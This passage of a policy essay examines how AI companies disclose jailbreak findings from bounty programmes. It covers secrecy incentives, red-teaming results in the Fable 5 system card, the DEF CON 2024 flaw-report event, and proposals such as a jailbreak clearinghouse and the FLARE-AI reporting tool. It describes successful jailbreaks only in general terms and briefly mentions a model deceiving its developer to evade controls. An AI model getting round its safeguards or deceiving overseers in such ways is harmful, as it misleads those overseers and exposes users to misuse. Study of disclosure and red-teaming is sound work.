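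The government's response may also make companies less likely to disclose future findings. Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Companies that saw a rival's best model taken off the market over one narrow jailbreak have a new reason to keep quiet about their own.

### Publication and the speed of repairs

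Withholding findings would matter less if companies fixed flaws just as quickly in private. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues studied ordinary software using records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosing a vulnerability made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

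To illustrate such an increase, suppose that a vendor has a 1% chance each day, an invented figure, of patching a secret vulnerability. It would patch half of all such vulnerabilities within about 69 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5%, it would patch half within about 27 days. The example shows why critics of secrecy care about the estimate. Six weeks less exposure may be worth more to users than anything they could learn from the published details.

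Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded faster to more severe vulnerabilities, and more slowly to those that CERT/CC had not disclosed. The second result suggests that the publisher's identity matters, perhaps because a vendor may find it easier to ignore a stranger's post than an advisory from an organization whose notices its customers read.

The estimate comes from observing vendors, not from randomly choosing which vulnerabilities to disclose, so the disclosed ones may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected how fast vendors patched them. A quick patch also isn't necessarily a good one. Disclosure exposes users to attack until the patch arrives, so faster patching alone doesn't show that disclosure made them safer.

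Applying the result to AI requires further caution, because an AI developer may only be able to add a filter. Anthropic's new classifier shows that a developer under pressure can add one within weeks, but most of that pressure came from the government's order. Publication seems likely to hurry an AI company too, since a company tempted to hide a finding to protect its reputation would have the same reason to fix one that is public. There is no comparable estimate for jailbreaks to show how much faster it would act.

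### What defenders of company control can reply

One reply is that companies do publish results that make them look bad. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak in only a few hours that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. Anthropic released the model while this testing continued.

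The same document describes how Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, exploited a vulnerability in the Firefox browser using Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards, after spending five days adapting its method to the final version. Anthropic's own automated attacker completed 5% of its test tasks against Fable 5. Anthropic did not consider this a major weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

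Anthropic's disclosure that most of the testing was on a different model is evidence against the idea that companies suppress everything awkward. Critics can use it to challenge the 1,000-hour claim, which they couldn't have done if Anthropic had published only the headline. It can't show that nothing worse was left out, because Anthropic chose what to include. Readers also have to look for it. News reports carried the reassuring 1,000-hour figure, but the disclosure is on page 67 of a document with more than 300 pages.

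Defenders can also argue that some secrecy is warranted, which is plainly true of a working CBRN jailbreak and the answers it produced. But this doesn't answer Levermore's worry, because safety is a convenient excuse for withholding findings when it is so often a good reason. Outsiders therefore need some way to tell which redactions are justified.

A better reply is that partial release gives the public more information than closure. Levermore's complaint is strong if a company would otherwise have published everything. For a CBRN bounty, however, the company would realistically publish nothing otherwise, and even a heavily redacted summary is better than that. Forbidding redaction could therefore push companies towards closed programmes and leave the public with less information.

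A partial release can be worse than none if it misleads readers. If a company publishes ten minor jailbreaks but omits an eleventh that worked on everything, readers may conclude that the model's safeguards are sound. If it had published nothing, they would at least have known that they had no information about the safeguards. A partial release is an improvement only if the company also says how much is missing.

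### How to tell protective from self-serving withholding

A count of withheld findings would be the simplest evidence, and it would be of almost no use to an attacker. If a company reported withholding 75 of 150 accepted submissions, outsiders would know how much was missing but not why, since half might be too many to withhold from a bias bounty and too few from one on biological weapons.

The motive would show up in which findings the company withheld. If it is protecting the public, withholding should depend on how dangerous a finding is. If it is protecting itself, withholding should also depend on how embarrassing the finding is, even among those that are harmless. Suppose that a reviewer from outside the company sorted all 150 submissions and found the following:

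| | Embarrassing to the company | Not embarrassing |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous to publish | 18 of 20 withheld (90%) | 27 of 30 withheld (90%) |
| Harmless to publish | 24 of 40 withheld (60%) | 6 of 60 withheld (10%) |

These invented numbers add up to the same 75 withheld submissions. The withholding in the top row looks protective, because the company withheld nine in ten dangerous findings whether or not they were embarrassing. In the bottom row, the company was six times as likely to withhold a harmless finding if it was embarrassing. Safety can't explain that difference, but privacy or trade secrets might explain some of it, so the reviewer would have to ask about those reasons before accusing anyone.

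Public reasons for withholding submissions would let outsiders do a rougher version of this test without seeing them. Levermore argued that judges should publish by default and publicly justify any decision that a submission is too dangerous to release. The model for this was OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which described dangerous prompts and replies with some details blacked out. The reasons have to be specific, because "withheld for safety" would fit any finding. If the reason were "withheld because the prompt still works on two other companies' models", those companies could confirm or deny it.

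If a company withholds a prompt because it still works, that reason expires once every affected developer has blocked it. A company acting in good faith should therefore be willing to set a date or condition for releasing most of what it withholds, and to explain any extension. It can fairly refuse to do so for instructions on making a pathogen. Anthropic's reported ban on discussing even resolved jailbreaks is harder to defend, at least where it covers general descriptions of jailbreaks that no longer work anywhere.

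How a company reports failed attacks can also indicate why it withholds successful ones. Both can contain equally sensitive details about how a safeguard works. If a company describes at length how its filters stopped an expert's attack, but says a similar account of their failure is too dangerous to publish, it is probably withholding that account for another reason.

A company can hide a finding as effectively by grading it low as by redacting it, so outsiders would also need to know how many submissions the company rejected or marked down. An independent expert could regrade a random sample in confidence. If the company's grade was higher about as often as it was lower when their grades differed, the cause would probably be that severity is hard to judge. If the company's grade was nearly always lower, the simplest explanation would be that it was grading in its own favour.

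## Who else could decide what is released

An independent expert who regrades a company's submissions can catch it downplaying its flaws, but only if the company allows the review. Other proposals would bind the company in advance or let someone else help decide what the public sees. Most have not been tried, though organisers tested a version of one at a hacker conference in 2024.

### Rules for the company

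A promise to publish by default matters most if the company makes it before the bounty opens. Levermore's report for Rethink Priorities recommends announcing the disclosure policy in advance, because a company that has already read the submissions may find reasons to withhold them. A company that doesn't want to publish submissions itself can let participants publish them when that is safe.

Letting participants publish, as several teams did after OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b contest, is a useful backup when the organiser is slow. A policy could set a deadline for the organiser's release and explicitly allow participants to publish anything safe if the organiser misses it.

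In 2022 the Algorithmic Justice League, which studies harm from AI systems, examined whether bug bounties could be used to find such harm. It interviewed HackerOne's leaders and people who had run a bounty for the Pentagon. It concluded that companies typically keep a right of non-disclosure, and that the way bounty platforms earn money tends to make them favour companies when deciding what to publish. AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022) lists the League's recommendations, including one to "guarantee some form of public disclosure". A company could do this by publishing a single total, though OpenAI's announcements of its biology bounties don't include even that.

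Barton-Cooper and Gleave would put a similar guarantee into the NDA. Participants could eventually describe their work in general terms, and they could notify governments and any other developer whose model has the same weakness. Someone in OpenAI's biology programme could then warn Google without asking OpenAI first. This reform needs only a new contract, but the company has to offer it.

They also want companies to publish their grading criteria in enough detail for a specialist to apply them. A finder who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The company could still overrule the expert, but its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. A company that regularly marked down serious jailbreaks would therefore be publishing evidence of it. The criteria for biological weapons would need careful editing, since an attacker could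 learn from a very detailed list which information matters most.

Ordinary bug bounties already discourage companies from rejecting valid reports. AI Village, which ran the 2024 event, explains that a bounty has to justify its refusals, unlike a contest, whose organiser owes the losers no explanation. The bounty platform Bugcrowd has a fund that pays finders when a company wrongly refuses to, and may remove companies that cause too many such payments. When a company runs its own programme, a finder whose report is rejected can go public immediately, because the company has just said there is no vulnerability. An NDA that covers every finding, like OpenAI's, removes the threat of publication.

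### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Most of these rules assume that the company and the finder agree that there is a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a way to settle disputes about this. The company first publishes an extended model card, which states the system's purpose (its intent) and limits (its scope). Any unexpected behaviour outside the stated intent and scope then counts as a flaw. For instance, a company might claim that its image generator depicts people in various professions at the demographic rates found in the United States, which anyone can test.

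A report then goes through up to three stages:

1. The company checks that the finder's examples support the claim.
2. It decides whether the behaviour violates the model card.
3. If it rejects the report for any reason, the finder can appeal to an independent panel.

The panel is needed partly because AI systems are expected to make mistakes. One email that slips past a spam filter proves very little, but a repeatable way past the filter is worth reporting. A company may argue, perhaps correctly, that the finder picked unrepresentative examples. To check, the panel can ask for the company's own data and examine it in confidence if it is too sensitive for the finder to see. A panel like this could have checked the logs that only Anthropic could read in the dispute over Pliny's claimed jailbreak of Fable 5.

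The panel can also decide that a problem outside the model card deserves public disclosure, if it arises in a common use of the system. But Cattell and colleagues don't explain how the panel would make an unwilling company comply. They suggest that the expert panels already planned for AI audits could serve as this panel, and they expect few disputes to reach it.

The greatest weakness is that the company writes the model card. If the company claims very little, its product can hardly violate the claims. Cattell and colleagues cite a model from the French company Mistral whose card was too sparse for their process. Their rule about common uses would help, since a company couldn't avoid reports about a common use by leaving it off the card. Someone would still have to decide how many customers make a use common.

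### Paid flaw reports at DEF CON 32

The organisers of Generative Red Team 2 put the idea into practice in August 2024 at the hacker conference DEF CON 32. Over two days, participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They earned a bounty if their report justified a change to the model's documentation.

Cattell and colleagues had planned for independent experts to settle disputes. In the process AI Village described for participants, a "vendor panel" from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged each report first, and the event's organisers heard appeals. Volunteers took the participants' side and helped them improve their reports. The organisers were less independent than outside experts, since they had chosen the model and wanted the event to go well, but they didn't own the product. It's unclear whether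 or how often they overruled the panel.

The judges wanted evidence of a general problem. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* notes that participants had to show their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, a higher standard than at the previous year's event. Many hackers sent single prompts that had worked once. After half a day of judging, the panel raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 and added a $50 tier for single prompts, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and earn $50 for each, so the panel had stopped paying for single ones by the end of the day.

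*To Err is AI*, McGregor and colleagues' account of the event, describes a security engineer who was frustrated by these changes but learned to demonstrate broader failures. The engineer won $2,350, almost a third of the $7,400 the panel paid out from a $10,000 fund. The small payments kept the engineer interested long enough to find something better, which suggests that a bounty with high standards should still offer beginners a modest reward.

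Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The model card seemed to allow this use, so the panel changed the card to rule it out. The public got the warning almost at once, a good result for a flaw that nobody could fix over a weekend. But the model could still give bad legal advice, and the advice would no longer count as a violation of the card if someone reported it again. A less honest company could rewrite its model card in the same way to stop known flaws from counting as violations.

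The panel also discovered from the reports that OLMo's safety filter was set up more permissively than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted the model to refuse instead of returning a fixed refusal, which would have been safer. Because the system logged every prompt and output, participants could not hide their failed attempts, and spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match the data.

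The panel judged all 200 reports, with legal and other specialists on hand, but McGregor and colleagues think this was possible partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds. Reports from doctors or from users in other countries would have needed a wider range of experts. The Allen Institute was also unusually willing to be scrutinized. It had published its model openly and agreed to have the model's flaws judged in a crowded room, so the event is weak evidence of how a company with a valuable product would respond to an unwelcome appeal.

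### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main proposal, from August 2026, is a clearinghouse that would serve all developers. It would have four jobs:

- **Intake:** accept reports all year from people whose identity it has checked, under the narrower kind of NDA described above.
- **Grading:** judge severity by one set of criteria, with outside specialists to confirm that a model's answers are as dangerous as they look.
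- **Coordinated fixing:** notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help developers share their fixes.
- **Publication:** after the embargo, help the finder publish with credit, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release statistics on the number of jailbreaks in each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

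The statistics would be the most valuable part for outsiders, who could at last compare developers' records. But a popular model may have more reported jailbreaks only because more people attack it, so the clearinghouse should also publish how many people tested each model.

The proposal is modeled on CERT/CC, which mostly deals with finders who have promised the vendor nothing. But someone who has signed OpenAI's current NDA probably couldn't take a jailbreak to the clearinghouse without OpenAI's permission. The clearinghouse therefore needs companies to change their NDAs, or finders to come to it before signing one. It would also have to compete with OpenAI's $50,000 reward while relying on funding from developers, including OpenAI.

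This funding also threatens its independence. The League's warning about bounty platforms would apply to a clearinghouse that developers paid for, especially as they would also help write the grading criteria. A developer that disliked the clearinghouse's statistics could threaten to leave. Developers could reduce this risk by committing the money several years in advance and leaving decisions about publication to a board they didn't appoint.

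Philanthropists could fund bounties instead. Levermore estimated that an independent organisation could run one trial bounty with about $500,000 in prizes and four months of staff time, though a permanent clearinghouse with specialists on call would surely cost much more. Levermore also warned that running a bounty without the developer's consent could damage relations with the developer, whose cooperation is needed to fix any problems found.

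Another danger is a flood of worthless reports. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how the software project curl permanently closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. At that rate, staff have to examine more than 20 reports on average to find one real flaw. In March 2026, HackerOne paused a bounty for open-source software for similar reasons.

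AI reviewers can help with the sorting, but they can all make the same mistake. In one test in *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 AI agents, some instructed to look for errors, unanimously endorsed a vulnerability that a single practical test showed didn't exist. A clearinghouse would likewise have to run each submitted prompt on the model. This is easy for a chatbot's existing safeguards but requires the developer's help if the model is unreleased. Checking identities would discourage mass submissions but would also turn away some researchers who prefer to stay anonymous.

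### What FLARE-AI does and who uses it

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, is meant to solve the narrower problem of getting a report to everyone who needs it. Longpre and colleagues designed it by comparing 12 reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, which the recipient needs to know to judge how urgent the report is.

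Finders wanted a short form, while developers wanted details such as the model's version and whether the finder had reached it through a website or another company's product. FLARE-AI therefore has only six required fields but up to 30 in total, and shows people the ones that fit their case. It begins with three questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
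- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

The finder can download the finished report without sending it to anyone, and by default FLARE-AI keeps no copy. If the finder chooses to share it, the tool suggests recipients based on the models and kind of flaw involved, and can send the same report to several developers, security agencies and databases. Developers can receive the full technical details while a public database gets only what is safe to publish.

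FLARE-AI doesn't judge whether a flaw is real or set an embargo. In Longpre and colleagues' comparison, it has no public disclosure route, so a report becomes public only if the finder or a recipient publishes it. It also can't release a finder from an NDA.

FLARE-AI was still at an early stage in summer 2026. Longpre and colleagues offered a public demonstration and said that several recipients had committed to connecting their systems. Security researchers had tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August that the tool could send reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process, but depended on AI developers choosing to engage. Neither account covers how many reports people have sent through it or whether any led to a fix. The tool is a promising way to save finders work, but there is no evidence yet that it speeds up repairs.

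### British guidance and the American clearinghouse

In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute suggested principles for programmes that collect ways to bypass AI safeguards. Their joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, considers how far cybersecurity methods can help. According to Professional Security, the two bodies drew partly on the institute's experience of judging a Gray Swan contest.

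The two bodies advised companies to define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that triage could be expensive. This advice is sensible, but a company could follow all of it and publish nothing. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* describes programmes through which the public can report problems, although its title could suggest support for publishing those reports. It lists how public and open the programmes should be among the questions that the two bodies left for further research.

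The US government has ordered a clearinghouse, but for a different purpose. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a clearinghouse for identifying and fixing software vulnerabilities. Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* explains that the order concerns vulnerabilities that advanced AI models may discover. The clearinghouse is thus meant for vulnerabilities that AI finds in other software, not for jailbreaks, which bypass the AI's own safeguards.

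One bounty submission may contain both a jailbreak and a software vulnerability. If a participant jailbreaks a model and the model then finds a new vulnerability in a web browser, the clearinghouse could help the browser's maker fix it. The prompt that got past the model's safeguards would still have to reach the AI developer some other way. In June 2026, Anthropic promised separately to take part in the clearinghouse and to notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

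Anthropic made both promises voluntarily. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order favours voluntary cooperation and disclaims any power to require companies to get a licence or advance approval for their models. It's unclear whether the clearinghouse has started work.

Levermore expected governments to have less expertise in AI safety than AI companies, but a better democratic mandate to decide how much risk is acceptable. The first point is now weaker, at least in Britain, where the AI Security Institute found a partial jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours. But a government that understands a finding may still not publish it. The US government took Fable 5 off the market without releasing its evidence, and other governments may have diplomatic or intelligence reasons for secrecy.

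### Do incident-reporting laws cover bounty findings?

The main reporting duties in the EU and California mostly apply after harm occurs, so they don't cover most bounty findings. Longpre and colleagues point to Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to outcomes such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

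A participant who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, and tells only the developer, has caused none of these. But a bias finding may reveal an incident that the provider has to report. If a participant shows that a company's hiring software has been unlawfully rejecting applicants, the harm has already happened.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers the developers of the most advanced models. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm, such as an injury caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An ordinary jailbreak found through a bounty fits none of the four. Later amendments and other states' laws may set a lower threshold, so a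 company would need to check the current rules wherever it operates.

A company could comply fully with a requirement to report incidents to a regulator without the public learning anything about the finding.

Legislators could instead require AI companies to run a disclosure process. Cattell and colleagues note that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act already requires this of software manufacturers and that the US Food and Drug Administration requires it of medical device makers. A similar rule for AI could oblige developers to accept reports, reply within a fixed time and publish totals, without requiring them to release any prompts.

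### Power to publish and the danger of stored attacks

The options differ most in who controls publication and how many working attacks end up in one place:

| Option | Independence | Expertise | Funding | Power to publish | Attacks it would store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with binding rules | Low | High for its own models | The company | Full control, within its promises | Those it already receives |
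| Appeal panel | High if the company doesn't choose the members | Needs specialists for each subject | Not settled | Can call for disclosure, but may not be able to enforce it | Disputed cases only |
| Clearinghouse | Limited while developers pay | Broad, with outside specialists | Developers, at least for bounties | Depends on agreements with developers and finders | Many, from every developer |
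| FLARE-AI | Leaves the choice of recipients to the finder | Doesn't judge reports | Long-term funding unclear | None | None by default, though recipients keep copies |
| Government body | Independent of companies, but not of politics | Strong in some countries | Taxpayers | Whatever the law allows | Potentially many |

Only a law could give an outside body power over a company that refuses to cooperate. Without a law, a panel or clearinghouse has to rely on contracts and on companies' reluctance to be publicly embarrassed by leaving. That may be enough for the large developers, which have customers and governments to reassure. It's much less likely to work on a company like SpaceXAI, which gave Barton-Cooper no personal reply.

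The clearinghouse would create the most serious storage problem. Its database would contain attacks on several companies' best models and record which attacks were still unfixed. Suppose it receives ten valid jailbreaks a month. It would hold about ten working attacks at any time if developers took 30 days to fix each one, and about 30 if they took 90 days. These numbers are invented, but slower repairs would make a theft of the database more damaging, as well as leaving users exposed for longer.

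Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaws centrally would attract people who want to exploit them, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store reports. But under its approach, a finder who sends a dangerous prompt to six organisations creates six copies, and an attacker may be able to steal it from the least secure recipient. For a CBRN jailbreak, the finder should send the full prompt only to developers that need it to fix the flaw, and give everyone else a general description.

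A clearinghouse could also delete the most dangerous material early. Specialists need the model's answer to grade a jailbreak, but once they have agreed on the grade, there is little reason to keep an answer that contains instructions for a weapon. There is more reason to keep the prompts, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to host shared datasets that developers can use to train their filters. It could keep these datasets on a separate system where developers can train on them but not download them. The clearinghouse doesn't need the prompts or the answers to publish statistics, so it could continue publishing each developer's record after deleting both.
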